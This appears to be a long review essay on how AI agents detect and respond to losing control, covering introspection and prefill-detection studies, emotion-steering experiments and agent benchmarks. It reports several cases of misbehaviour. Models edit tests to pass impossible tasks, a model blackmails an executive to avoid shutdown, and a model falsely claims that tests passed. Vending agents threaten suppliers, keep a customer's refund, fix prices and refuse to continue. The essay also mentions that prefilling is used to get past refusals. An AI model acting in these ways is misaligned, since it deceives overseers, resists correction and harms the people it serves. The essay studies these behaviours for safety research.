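An alarm that always triggers the same response does not let an agent choose between asking a question and checking something itself, depending on the doubt. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, trained a small model, which they call a controller, to choose the kind of action a tool-using agent takes next. The controller has up to four options: ask the user, search for information without changing anything, take an action that can be undone, or take one that cannot. The agent then writes the question or carries out the action itself.

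The training data came from ToolSandbox, a benchmark in which an agent uses simulated tools and talks to a simulated user. The researchers saved 1,036 decision points, made a copy of the environment for each available option, forced the agent to take that option for one turn and let it finish the task. They scored each option as

value = success − interaction cost − critical error

A critical error is an irreversible action that the environment accepts without the required authorisation. Before sending a message to a contact whose details are unclear, the controller might make these predictions, which use invented numbers.

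| Option | Success | Cost | Critical error | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the contacts | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.68 |
| Ask the user | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| Send the message | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Asking gives the best chance of success, but searching is cheaper and nearly as effective, so the controller would search.

The controller also hands control back to the original agent (not to a person) for the rest of the task if it proposes the same option three times in a row. Without this rule, the controller overrode 93% of the agent's decisions and lowered the ToolSandbox score, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.07. With it, the controller overrode 23% and raised the score by 0.03. The controller's training may explain the difference, because each example recorded the effect of one forced choice followed by the agent's normal behaviour, not the effect of a long series of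 overrides.

On 89 new families of tasks, the score rose by 0.058, 0.022 and 0.025 for agents with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The evidence for these gains is weak, because Liu and colleagues report three intervals that account for the similarity of tasks within a family, one for the original tasks and two for the new ones, and all three include zero. The controller's learned preferences may also matter less than how often it intervenes. A simple schedule that forced the same option at about the same rate gained 0.008, and its difference from the learned controller could be due to chance.

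The agent scored higher, but critical errors became more common in every evaluation for which the researchers report them, by 0.4 to 2.2 percentage points. The controller also asked for help at only 0.36% of recorded decision points. Liu and colleagues used 24 pairs of situations to test whether it would ask when necessary. In one version of each pair, the agent could look up a missing fact, and in the other, only the user knew it. The controller preferred looking for the fact to asking for it in both versions of every pair.

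Two rules that the researchers adapted from earlier work overrode the agent at every decision, usually by asking a question, and scored about 0.15 and 0.14 lower than the controller. These results apply to the adapted rules, not to the full systems they came from.

The training labels were unstable too. When the researchers repeated the labelling with different random seeds, the best option changed at 345 of 725 decision points. A single run of each option is often not enough to show which is best.

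A different problem appeared on a second benchmark, which has customer-service tasks for shops and airlines. The agent could also end these tasks by handing them over, and the trained controller chose to do so at all 6,771 decisions. To save time, the researchers had cut the copied runs short after a fixed number of turns, and the benchmark gives unfinished runs a score of zero. Handing over ended the run properly, so it was the only option that could score above zero. The controller had learned to hand over because of this scoring, so its apparent caution had nothing to do with uncertainty.

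## Language models that notice words they did not choose

An agent can judge whether its actions still work only if it knows which actions were its own. A language model's record of its past actions is the text of the conversation, which labels some passages as the model's replies. Other people can edit that text. "Prefilling" means placing text in the model's reply as if the model had written it. Researchers prefill replies in safety tests, and some users do it to get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse.

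A prefilled word is a simple case of lost control because it appears as the model's output although the model did not choose it. Several experiments have tested whether a model can detect such words.

### The "bread" experiment

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested Anthropic's Claude models in three steps:

1. The user shows the model an ordinary sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and asks what word comes to mind.
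2. The researcher fills in the model's reply with a random word, such as "bread".
3. The user asks whether the model meant to say that or whether it was an accident.

The models usually answer, correctly, that it was an accident. They could work this out by rereading the conversation, since bread has nothing to do with crooked paintings, or by consulting a trace of what they had been about to say. To find out which they do, Lindsey changed the trace without changing the text.

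Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every word it reads, and the model can use these when it processes later words. Lindsey recorded the activations just before the model answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for 100 other words. The difference is a pattern that represents bread. "Concept injection" means adding such a pattern to the activations while the model processes something else. Lindsey added the pattern to the activations for the words of the sentence, which came before the prefilled reply.

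When the pattern was present, the model often accepted "bread" as its own choice and made up a reason for it. In one example, it then called its explanation bizarre and backed away from it.

Lindsey repeated the test with 50 pairs of sentences and words and measured the "apology rate", the share of answers in which the model disowned the word.

| Injected pattern | Where | Apology rate |
|---|---|---|
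| None | – | High, since models typically disown the word |
| The prefilled word | On the sentence, before the reply | Lower, within a certain range of layers |
| A random other word | On the sentence, before the reply | Higher than with the matching word |
| The prefilled word | On the follow-up question, after the reply | No similar fall |

Lindsey plots these rates but does not give the numbers. The fall was largest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested, and many of the others showed a smaller fall. The paper's success rate of about 20% comes from a different test, in which the researcher tells the model about concept injection and asks whether it detects an injected "thought".

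The control in the last row is the most informative. If the pattern merely made the model favour bread, injecting it during the follow-up question should have had the same effect, but it did not. The model's answer therefore depends on its state before the word appeared.

It is less clear what that state represents. The injection may have changed a stored intention to say "bread", or how the model understood the sentence, so that bread seemed a natural association when the model reconsidered it. Lindsey checked whether the model could still copy the sentence, but a model could copy every word correctly and still associate the sentence with bread. Lindsey treats the two possibilities as ends of a spectrum, from reading a stored intention to recomputing the answer from the raw text.

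### How far this resembles a comparator

The experiment has the parts of a comparator: an expected word, an observed word and a check of one against the other. Lindsey suggested that components called "concordance heads" could perform this check by comparing a word in the reply with what the earlier activations led the model to expect, but did not test this.

Comparators in theories of movement can detect that an arm missed its target, whereas this check tests whether the language model chose the word. A model normally picks each word from its own predictions, and nothing intervenes between choosing the word and producing it, so a large mismatch between a word and those predictions usually means that someone else supplied the word. The check does not show whether an action succeeded, because an agent can also produce actions that fail.

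An injection can also alter the word the model expects. After such an injection, the model claimed it had chosen a word when it had not, much as participants in Schreiner's experiments felt responsible for a green rectangle that their stroke had not earned.

### Lower uncertainty about its own text

The bread experiment depends on asking the model a question. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) looked for a signal that is present even when the model isn't asked anything.

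In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text written by others. Post-training then teaches it to write replies as an assistant. A model has little use for recognising its own text until it writes replies, so G. and Lindsey expected post-trained models to treat their own text differently. They measured the entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's prediction for each next word and found it was three to four times lower when a post-trained model continued its own text than when it continued other text.

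Entropy here is measured in nats, which use the natural logarithm instead of log₂. For Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, the median was 0.02 nats on its own replies, which means it was almost certain of the next word, and 1.74 nats on text from the web, which is equivalent to choosing among about six equally likely words.

This comparison changes the kind of text as well as the author, so G. and Lindsey also ran a stricter one. Five post-trained models answered the same 20 questions, and each model then read all the answers. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If one model's prose were just more predictable, the other models should also have had their lowest entropy on it. The pretrained version of Llama, which had no post-training, had nearly the same entropy on every model's answers.

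The effect grew with model size. It was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters. The gap between the model's own text and other models' text reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in models with about 70 billion. The abstract says the three- to fourfold difference holds across size classes, which does not fit the result for the smallest models in this stricter test.

To see when the effect appears, G. and Lindsey used OLMo-3, a 32-billion-parameter model whose developers published a copy after each stage of training.

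| Stage of training | What the model learns from | Lower entropy on its own text? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | General text | No |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example replies | Only where the text is labelled as the assistant's |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | Pairs of better and worse replies | Yes, whatever the label |
| Reinforcement learning | Its own attempts at tasks with checkable answers | Yes, with a wider gap |

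The effect appears before the last stage, which is surprising because the two earlier stages do not require the model to learn from its own live attempts. G. and Lindsey suggest that training on assistant replies makes the model more confident in them, so fewer words have a low predicted probability, which makes the model more confident still. They have not shown that this happens.

### How one surprising word affects the next prediction

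The chain reaction requires a link between surprise and uncertainty. When a model picks words from its own predictions, their average surprise in nats equals the entropy *H* of those predictions. A word with more surprise than *H* was therefore less likely than the model's usual choice.

To measure the effect of a single word, G. and Lindsey kept the preceding text fixed and added one word, sometimes a likely one and sometimes an unlikely one. They then measured the entropy *H*′ of the next prediction. The results roughly followed a straight line:

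(*H*′ − *H*) / *H* ≈ *a* × (surprise − *H*) / *H* + *β*

The sensitivity *a* was similar for the pretrained and post-trained models reading web text and for the post-trained model starting a reply in a chat. The constant *β* was near zero for both models on web text but strongly negative in the chat.

In an invented example, the model assigns three words probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%. The entropy of this distribution is 0.61 nats. In the table, *a* is 0.2, and *β* is 0 for web text and −0.4 for chat.

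| Probability of the added word | Surprise | Next entropy, web text | Next entropy, chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| 15% | 1.90 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| 5% | 3.00 | 1.09 | 0.84 |

In both settings, an unlikely word makes the model less certain about what comes next. On web text, the increases and decreases in certainty cancel out on average. In the chat, most words make the model more certain, and only a very unlikely one makes it less certain.

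This shows that the surprise of a word correlates with the entropy of the next prediction, but the correlation could arise because different words lead to different continuations. G. and Lindsey therefore changed the surprise signal directly, leaving the text the same. They grouped Llama's activations by how surprising the latest word was and averaged each group. Pushing the activations towards a high-surprise average raised the entropy of the next prediction, and pushing them towards a low-surprise average lowered it.

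They did the same with activations sorted by the model's own entropy. These also formed an orderly pattern from which a researcher could read the model's uncertainty, but pushing along it had almost no effect. Across a range of 0.93 nats, the output's entropy moved by 0.04 nats in chats and 0.06 on web text. So the model barely uses this record of its uncertainty to set that uncertainty, although it does use the record of its surprise. With the failure detectors for robot arms, it was likewise unclear whether a policy uses the information that a detector can find in its features.

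### Swapping the stored intention

Post-trained models also settle on a topic before they write anything. G. and Lindsey gave Llama open requests in eight areas, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and collected 50 answers to each. In every area, the post-trained model's answers clustered on fewer topics than the pretrained model's. When they prefilled the start of an answer on a different topic, the post-trained model's entropy stayed higher for the rest of the answer.

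They then tested whether Llama could report a prefill. They told it that there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the start of its reply, and asked it to answer the request, examine its answer and judge whether the start was its own. A language model stores numbers for each earlier word, called keys and values, and uses them to process later words. To find out what Llama's verdict depended on, the researchers replaced the numbers stored for one request with those for another.

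In one version, Llama answered the open request about food and correctly reported no prefill. The researchers then replaced its memory of the request with the memory of "Describe haggis". Llama's answer was about some other food, so it no longer matched the stored intention, and Llama reported a prefill that had never happened. In all eight areas, the swap produced a false report for at least one of the timings tried. Swapping at the first word of the reply worked in five of the eight, a more cautious figure because it does not pick the best timing for each area.

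The swap also worked in reverse. When the researchers prefilled a few words about haggis after the open request, Llama detected the prefill, but it no longer did once they swapped in the memory of the haggis request. In five areas where short prefills reliably triggered detection, the probability of a "prefilled" verdict was between 0.56 and 0.99 before the swap. Afterward, it was below 0.01 in four areas and 0.16 in the fifth. Since the swap can either create or suppress a report, it doesn't simply make the model more likely to report a prefill.

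### Why explicit reports use a different mechanism

The surprise signal would be an obvious basis for these verdicts, but G. and Lindsey give two reasons to think that it isn't.

The first is timing. The swap worked even after Llama had finished its answer and was about to examine it. By then, the model had processed every word, and any surprise had already occurred. The model must therefore compare the answer with its stored intention when it judges whether it intended the answer. This is consistent with the failure of the late injection in Lindsey's control, because the swap, though made late, still changed the memory of an early part of the conversation.

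The second reason comes from splitting the swap's effect on the activations into two parts, one along the directions that represent surprise and entropy and the other containing everything else. Applying only the first part left the verdict unchanged, while applying only the second reproduced the swap's full effect on the verdict.

A model can therefore become less certain after a foreign word without reporting it, or report a foreign word that never surprised it. Wang and Mahajan (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found a related split in newer models when they prefilled answers that contradicted the models' usual preferences. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of these answers and never flagged one of its own. Models often returned to their usual preference without mentioning that anything was wrong. An unfamiliar style mainly affected whether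 a model flagged the text, while an unfamiliar preference mainly affected whether it returned to its usual one.

For self-monitoring, correcting a problem matters more than reporting it. A supervisor who reads only the reports would miss many cases in which the model had already corrected itself, and could not assume that a model that reports a problem will also act on it.

### Replication in an open model

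Outside researchers cannot inspect or edit the activations of Claude models. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, whose weights are public, to repeat part of Lindsey's work. They replicated the detection of injected concepts, but not the test with prefilled words.

Researchers injected a concept while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation, then removed it and asked whether the model had detected an injected thought. Both messages in that exchange were fixed in advance, so the model could not infer the injection from anything it had written.

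With a plain prompt, the model almost always said no. The probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. When the researchers added a document that explained how a model could access its earlier states, the probability rose to 39.9% with an injection but only to 0.8% without one.

Even when the model answered "no", its intermediate layers contained a signal of the injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues translated the activations of these layers into words to see what the model would have answered if it had stopped there. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layer 60 of 64, but the last few layers suppressed it.

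Other results make the effect harder to interpret. Accuracy was highest, at 84%, when the prompt gave a passage of meaningless filler text and then asked vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient". The explanatory document helped Qwen but lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75% to 38%. When the model had to pick the injected concept from a list of nine, the researchers could recover "programming" from its late layers almost every time, but never "cats" or "bread".

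### A default "no" and what switches it off

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google, detects injected concepts. When someone asks the model whether it detects an injected thought, features in its later layers, called "gates", promote the answer "no". Features in earlier layers, called "evidence carriers", each respond to different kinds of unusual activity. Together they suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer "yes".

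Resetting the gates to their ordinary activity during an injection cut the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%, so the model usually has to switch them off to report the injection. Naming the injected concept depends mostly on other mechanisms in later layers.

The same research found that training discourages true reports as well as false ones. Post-training teaches models to refuse some requests, and the researchers suspected that it also teaches them to deny having inner states. Removing the direction in the activations that drives refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Training one small added vector raised detection of concepts it had not been trained on by 75 percentage points, with no false alarms.

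Before post-training, Gemma answered "yes" about 40% of the time whether or not there was an injection. A version of OLMo could not distinguish trials with an injection from those without one after supervised fine-tuning, but it could after DPO. OLMo-3 already had lower entropy on its own text after supervised fine-tuning. The two abilities thus seem to develop separately, although the versions of OLMo and the tests were different.

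### How reliable are the reports?

When the researcher explained concept injection in advance, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the injected concept in only about 20% of trials, even at the layer and strength that worked best. Lindsey found no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. When the model was given no explanation and asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, its answer suggested awareness of the injected concept in 2 of 50 trials. An agent working on a task would also lack the explanation, since nobody would tell it when to check for anything unusual.

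Models can also make the opposite error. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, found that ten open models still reported about a quarter of altered replies as intended.

A correct "yes" may also have a simpler explanation than introspection. *Introspection or Entropy*, a forum post about experiments on 14 open models, attributes the shifts between "yes" and "no" to how confident the model was in its answer before the injection. If so, an injection that unsettles the model would move any hesitant "no" towards "yes". Lindsey found no such shift on unrelated questions where the answer was obviously "no". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues confirmed this for clear questions, but on questions that often confuse the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids, an injection moved the probability of "yes" by up to 26 percentage points. The largest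 shift on the question about injected thoughts was 39 points. Unsettling the model could therefore explain some of the effect in Qwen, though probably not all of it.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) repeated the experiment in open models with more controls. It found that the results depended heavily on the prompt's wording, but that some detection remained after the controls. It also analyzed the models' wrong guesses about the injected concept. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), this analysis suggests that models notice an anomaly but cannot reliably identify it, and often guess common words instead.

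*Can LLMs Introspect?* accepts that models can detect injections, but questions whether this shows that a model represents its own state. The model might only be detecting and reporting that something is irregular. The paper's main evidence, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues summarise it, is that models that detect injections cannot reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a matching change to the text they read. Like a smoke alarm that goes off for both fires and burnt toast, a model with this limitation is still useful if someone checks the cause of each report.

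Models can also detect how strong an injected concept is. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) reports that a model classified the strength as weak, moderate, strong or very strong with 70% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing.

A model's explanation of its report deserves less trust than the report itself. In one of G. and Lindsey's transcripts, Llama correctly reported a prefill and explained that a sentence was "a bit more poetic than my usual tone". But in their other tests, swapping stored numbers could reverse the verdict without changing the words, and therefore the style. Lindsey also warns that Claude's descriptions of what an injected thought feels like may be embellishment.

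### Control over words and control over effects

All of these signals concern whether the model chose its words. Gemini CLI did choose the command to create a folder, and it would have been right to say so. But it did not notice that the command had failed, and comparing its intended words with its actual words could not have revealed the failure.

Surprise could in principle also help an agent monitor the effects of its actions, because the output of a command enters the same stream of text as the model's own words. If an agent expects a command to succeed and reads an error message, the message should be surprising and make the next prediction less certain. G. and Lindsey did not test this. Their prompts were simple questions, and they point out that an agent's context mixes its own words with tool outputs and documents it did not write. Nobody knows how the surprise signal behaves when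 the model's own words alternate with text from other sources.

Surprise may be a poor sign that an agent is losing control. An unusual file name is surprising even when everything is going well, while an error message that the agent has seen five times in a row is no longer surprising, though its actions are still failing. Higher entropy does not in itself make an agent cautious, just as low precision did not in the simulated maze agent. In Hathidara's trained agents, the entropy of the words was a poor predictor of whether a run would succeed.

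In a direct test, researchers would take recorded runs of a coding agent and replace the result of one successful command with a realistic failure. They could then measure whether the internal surprise signal rises at that point, and whether the agent checks the result before its next command. Repeating the test with a harmless but equally unusual output would show whether the signal responds to failure or only to novelty.

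## Agents that become less careful after repeated failure

An agent that detects its own failure may then act worse. The simulated maze agent did not become careful as its confidence fell. After setbacks, some language-model agents have stopped using helpful tools, threatened a supplier over goods that had in fact arrived, or tampered with the tests they had to pass.

### Gemini's "panic" in Pokémon

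Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro played Pokémon Blue, a video game in which the player explores a map and battles with a team of creatures. Joel Zhang, an independent developer, built the software that gives the model a screenshot and some data from the game's memory, then turns the model's replies into button presses. For difficult routes, the model can call a "pathfinder" tool, a second copy of Gemini instructed to work out a path and check it against the map.

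The creatures lose health in battle, and each has a limited supply of "power points" for its attacks. When either ran low, the model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it had to heal the team or escape from the dungeon immediately. During these stretches its reasoning became visibly worse, and it sometimes stopped using the pathfinder. Google calls this "agent panic", and it happened often enough for viewers of the live stream to notice.

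Healing a weak team is a cautious plan, but the model stopped using its route-finding tool when it needed a way out. Language models tend to continue patterns in their context, so repeated urgent sentences about healing may have led the model to write more of them and less about navigation. Google did not test this explanation. It reports only that panic "appears to correlate" with poorer reasoning, and it does not count the episodes or compare them with equally hard stretches in which the team was healthy.

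The model recovered from other setbacks in the same game. After losing to an opponent called Misty, it spent over 24 hours training two creatures suited to fighting hers and won the rematch. Another time, the character got stuck on a square that Zhang's software made almost impossible to leave, and the model tried various methods for four hours before flying to another town. Delay didn't make its position worse in either case, whereas a weak team in a dungeon can lose more health with every step.

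### A late delivery and a report to the FBI

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had language-model agents run a simulated vending machine. Each agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It orders stock by email and instructs a second program, the "sub-agent", to fill the machine, set prices and collect cash. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages but ends early if the agent cannot pay the fee for ten days in a row.

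Claude 3.5 Sonnet's business was worth $2,218 at the end of a run, on average, compared with $844 for the one human tester. But its worst run ended with $476, less than it had started with. Failed runs by different models usually began with the same mistake:

1. A supplier emailed the agent an expected delivery date.
2. On the morning of that date, the agent assumed that the goods had arrived and told the sub-agent to put them in the machine.
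3. The goods were not due until later in the day, so the sub-agent reported an error.
4. Instead of waiting or checking the inventory again, the agent settled on another explanation and acted on it.

Unlike Gemini CLI, these agents registered the error, but they drew the wrong conclusion from it.

In the shortest Claude 3.5 Sonnet run, the agent also misread the rules and concluded that ten days without sales would end the business. It searched for a support team that did not exist, sent urgent emails to unnamed executives, and announced that it was closing down. When the simulation kept charging the $2 daily fee, the agent reported the charges to the FBI as a cybercrime. The program kept prompting it to continue, but it refused, saying "the business is dead".

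Other models broke down in different ways. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its inventory once, before an order arrived, and then accused the supplier of keeping its money. It emailed the supplier every day, cutting its deadline from 30 days to one second and eventually demanding over $30,000 for an order worth $272.50. OpenAI's o3-mini began to describe its tool calls in prose instead of making them, and made no tool calls for about 1,300 messages. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half of its starting money.

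The agents could have corrected their misreading of the deliveries by checking the inventory again. Instead, they relied on their own earlier messages as evidence when choosing their next steps. Once its context contained a notice that the business had closed, Sonnet mistook an ordinary fee for theft. The Gemini report describes a similar problem in Pokémon, which it calls "context poisoning." False statements entered the model's list of goals and its summaries, and the model kept acting on them. It spent many hours looking for an item that exists only in a later remake of the game.

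One of the vending runs recovered. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared at message 245 that its business had failed. At message 1,081, it reread an old delivery email and saw, by comparing dates, that the supplier had sent it after the agent tried to stock the machine. It then told the sub-agent to try again, and sales resumed.

Financial pressure does not fully explain the breakdowns. When Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee for GPT-4o mini, the model did not sell more. It seemed to get stuck waiting for the next day instead of working towards a sale.

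### Did the agents run out of memory?

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Vending-Bench showed each agent only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, although agents could also save notes. If reaching this limit caused the breakdowns, agents should have stopped selling soon after they reached it. The table gives averages for five of the nine models the researchers compared.

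| Model | Memory full | Sales stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Day 51 | Day 102 |
| o3-mini | Day 52 | Day 86 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Day 33 | Day 35 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Day 32 | Day 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | Day 111 | Day 25 |

Across all nine models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.17, which Backlund and Petersson cite as evidence that long inputs alone do not explain the breakdowns. But leaving out one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, raises the correlation to 0.81. Even a high correlation would not show that full memory caused the failures, because an agent that gets through more simulated days per message will tend to reach both dates later.

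The dates are better evidence, and they show that a full memory was neither necessary nor sufficient for a breakdown. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full, while Haiku stopped selling 24 days before its memory filled up. GPT-4o mini also performed worse with a larger memory than with a smaller one. Losing old information may still have contributed to some breakdowns.

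### Newer models and the harder benchmark

Newer models earn much more. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the successor benchmark lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. A model's score is its final bank balance, averaged over five runs. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports scores of $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6, $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $3,591 for GPT-5.2.

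In a later test, three models ran competing vending machines, so the results are not directly comparable. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3.

These scores do not show how the models respond to setbacks. *AutoVend* (2026), another vending benchmark, points out that final results alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. An average over five runs can also hide a collapse, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average did on the original benchmark.

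The newer models also misbehaved while they were making money, so failure is not the only reason an agent may behave badly. TechRadar reports that Claude Opus 4.6 agreed to refund a customer for an expired chocolate bar and then kept the money. When it competed with other agents, it fixed the price of bottled water with a rival.

### A pattern for desperation in Claude

The vending transcripts show what the agents wrote but not what happened inside the models. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for internal patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represent emotions. They found them in three steps:

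1. The model wrote short stories in which a character experiences a particular emotion. There were 171 emotions, with 1,200 stories for each.
2. The researchers recorded the model's activations on these stories and averaged them for each emotion.
3. They subtracted the average across all the emotions, which left a distinct pattern for each one. They also removed components that were common in emotionally neutral text.

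As with the "bread" pattern, researchers can measure how strongly such a pattern is present, or add it to the model's activations.

The team then gave the model coding tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. One task was to write a function that adds up a list of numbers. The test allowed 0.0001 seconds for a list of 100,000 numbers, but Python's built-in function took about five times as long. The numbers in each test list happened to be evenly spaced, so a simple formula could give their sum almost instantly. A program that uses this formula passes the tests but can give wrong answers for other lists.

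In one transcript the researchers analysed in detail, the desperation pattern was weak during the first attempt. It grew stronger when a test failed, and stronger still as later attempts failed and the model considered the shortcut. The pattern weakened when the shortcut passed the tests, partly returned while the model checked its solution, then faded again.

### From correlation to cause

This sequence does not show that the desperation pattern causes cheating. A hard task might strengthen the pattern and separately make cheating more likely. Or the model might first decide to cheat, and that decision might strengthen the pattern.

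Sofroniew and colleagues tested for a causal effect by keeping the task the same and changing the pattern directly, a method called "steering". If the rate of cheating then changes by more than chance would explain, the intervention must have caused the change.

On the list task, the model cheated in 30% of runs without steering. Adding the desperation pattern at a strength of 0.05, or 5% of the typical size of the activations, raised this to 100%, and subtracting the same amount lowered it to zero. Across seven tasks, the model cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers subtracted the pattern at a strength of 0.1 and about 70% when they added it. A pattern for calm had the opposite effect: the model cheated about 65% of the time when they subtracted it and 10% when they added it.

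Steering shows that the pattern can change the model's behaviour, but not that the pattern becomes strong enough to do so in an ordinary run. Subtracting the pattern is a better test of this because it weakens what is already present in the run, but it can also push the activations outside their normal range.

Transcripts of runs with added desperation showed no clear signs of emotion. In one, the model calmly described its shortcut as an efficient method. Subtracting calm had more visible effects, such as words in capital letters and open talk of cheating. A state may therefore influence an agent's actions without being visible in its text.

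The effect is also more specific than a general negative mood. In another test, the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Adding desperation raised the blackmail rate from 22% to 72%, but adding either the "happy" or "sad" pattern lowered it. A single scale from good to bad, like the one in the simulated maze agent, would not capture this difference.

These findings don't show that the model feels desperate. The researchers derived the desperation pattern from stories about characters, and the model's emotion patterns respond to the situation of a user or fictional character as well as the assistant's. These patterns seem to track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, rather than a lasting mood. Sofroniew and colleagues call the effects on behaviour "functional emotions" and take no position on whether the model experiences anything.

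### A signal that a task is going badly

Desperation is only indirectly related to efficacy. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked for a pattern of activations that represents a task going badly. They had three open-weight models write stories about everyday tasks that went well or badly, without emotional words or examples of cheating. They called the difference in activations between the two kinds of story "task badness".

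To check what this pattern measured, each model was told that its fix had failed for the *N*th time and that the test had taken *M* seconds. Task badness rose with the number of failures, levelling off at around ten, but did not rise with the number of seconds, so it was responding to failure and not just to larger numbers.

They then gave the models software repairs with contradictory tests, where the right response was to report that the task was impossible. When Qwen3.6-27B cheated, it usually edited the tests. Over the ten turns before it cheated, task badness rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the size of the activations. In runs without cheating, it rose by only 0.2 percentage points. The size of the rise distinguished cheating runs from the others with an AUROC of 0.77.

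No fixed threshold would have worked as an alarm, because 73% of the honest runs at some point reached the level at which Qwen cheated in other runs. The signal also faded after the cheating. In runs where Qwen had tampered with the tests, it ended at 0.8%, close to its level on solvable tasks. In honest runs that failed, it ended at 5.6%. A monitor that checked only the end of each run would therefore have flagged the honest failures and missed the cheating.

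The next table shows what happened when the researchers subtracted task badness on a task where Qwen almost always cheated. The last column covers only runs without cheating, and they report it only for the three strongest settings.

| Strength | Runs with cheating | Replies to a failed test that point out the contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | – |
| −0.125 | 83% | – |
| −0.25 | 39% | 99% |
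| −0.375 | 10% | 54% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 10% |

Steering at −0.25 made Qwen more honest but did not make it respond properly to failure. It still recognised that the tests were contradictory, but in the runs where it did not cheat, it kept submitting honest fixes until it reached the limit instead of reporting the problem and stopping.

At −0.5, Qwen stopped cheating, but in 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly said the tests had passed when they had failed. A developer who looked only at the cheating rate would consider this the best setting, even though the agent could no longer interpret its own failures.

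The natural rise before cheating was about a tenth the size of a steering strength of 0.25, so these tests do not show how much that rise contributes to cheating in an ordinary run. The relationship also varies between models. On the same benchmark, the difference in task badness between cheating and honest runs was smaller in Gemma-4-31B. In GPT-OSS-20B, task badness was high in failing runs whether or not the model cheated.

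### The effects of plain rejection

Ordinary rejection can also affect a model's behaviour, even when nobody directly alters its activations. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) repeatedly rejected answers from Gemma 3 27B. The model showed more signs of frustration and broke more rules, and the rate at which it read an answer key rose by 38 percentage points. The researchers describe these results as preliminary.

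*Gemma Needs Help* (2026) also found that Gemma's replies became more frustrated over successive turns. In an early puzzle test, the share of highly frustrated replies rose from 0.8% on the first turn to 34% on the fifth. Of the models in its main tests, only Google's Gemma and Gemini models showed strong negative emotions, so failure does not always cause this reaction.

Jhaveri and colleagues cite evidence that a small amount of extra training removes Gemma's frustration under rejection. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that training a model not to express an emotion may hide the internal pattern instead of removing it. So developers need to check whether the model's behaviour and activations have changed as well as its wording.

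### Why people fall back on reflexes

People also behave differently when they have little control. In *Controllability governs the balance between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection*, Dorfman and Gershman (2019) showed participants coloured shapes and asked them to choose whether to press a key for each one. One shape earned a reward 75% of the time if they pressed, and another earned a reward 75% of the time if they didn't. People have a reflexive, or "Pavlovian", tendency to act when they see something associated with a reward, which helps with the first shape and hurts with the second.

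A third shape determined how much control participants had. Pressing for it earned a reward 80% of the time in the high-control condition and 50% in the low-control one. The measure of the reflex was how much more accurate participants were when they should press than when they should not. This gap was larger under low control in both experiments. The effects were small (0.31 and 0.18 standard deviations), and the gap shrank with practice.

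Dorfman and Gershman argue that the brain uses two predictors of reward and relies more on whichever predicts better. The Pavlovian predictor uses only the shape, while the instrumental predictor also uses the action. These predictors resemble the spectator and actor models in Ligneul's experiment.

Ignoring an action that doesn't affect the reward is sensible because it makes predictions more reliable. Suppose a reward arrives half the time whatever a person does, and the person has pressed in five trials and not pressed in five. An estimate of the reward rate from all ten trials has a standard error of 16 percentage points. Separate estimates for pressing and not pressing each have a standard error of 22 points, and the difference between them has a standard error of 32 points, so the person could easily mistake chance for an effect of pressing.

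The simpler predictor is a handicap when the action matters. If pressing succeeds 80% of the time and not pressing succeeds 20% of the time, and the person does each equally often, the simpler predictor settles at 50%. It is wrong by 30 percentage points about both actions, and more trials will not correct it. The instrumental predictor needs more data but eventually learns the difference.

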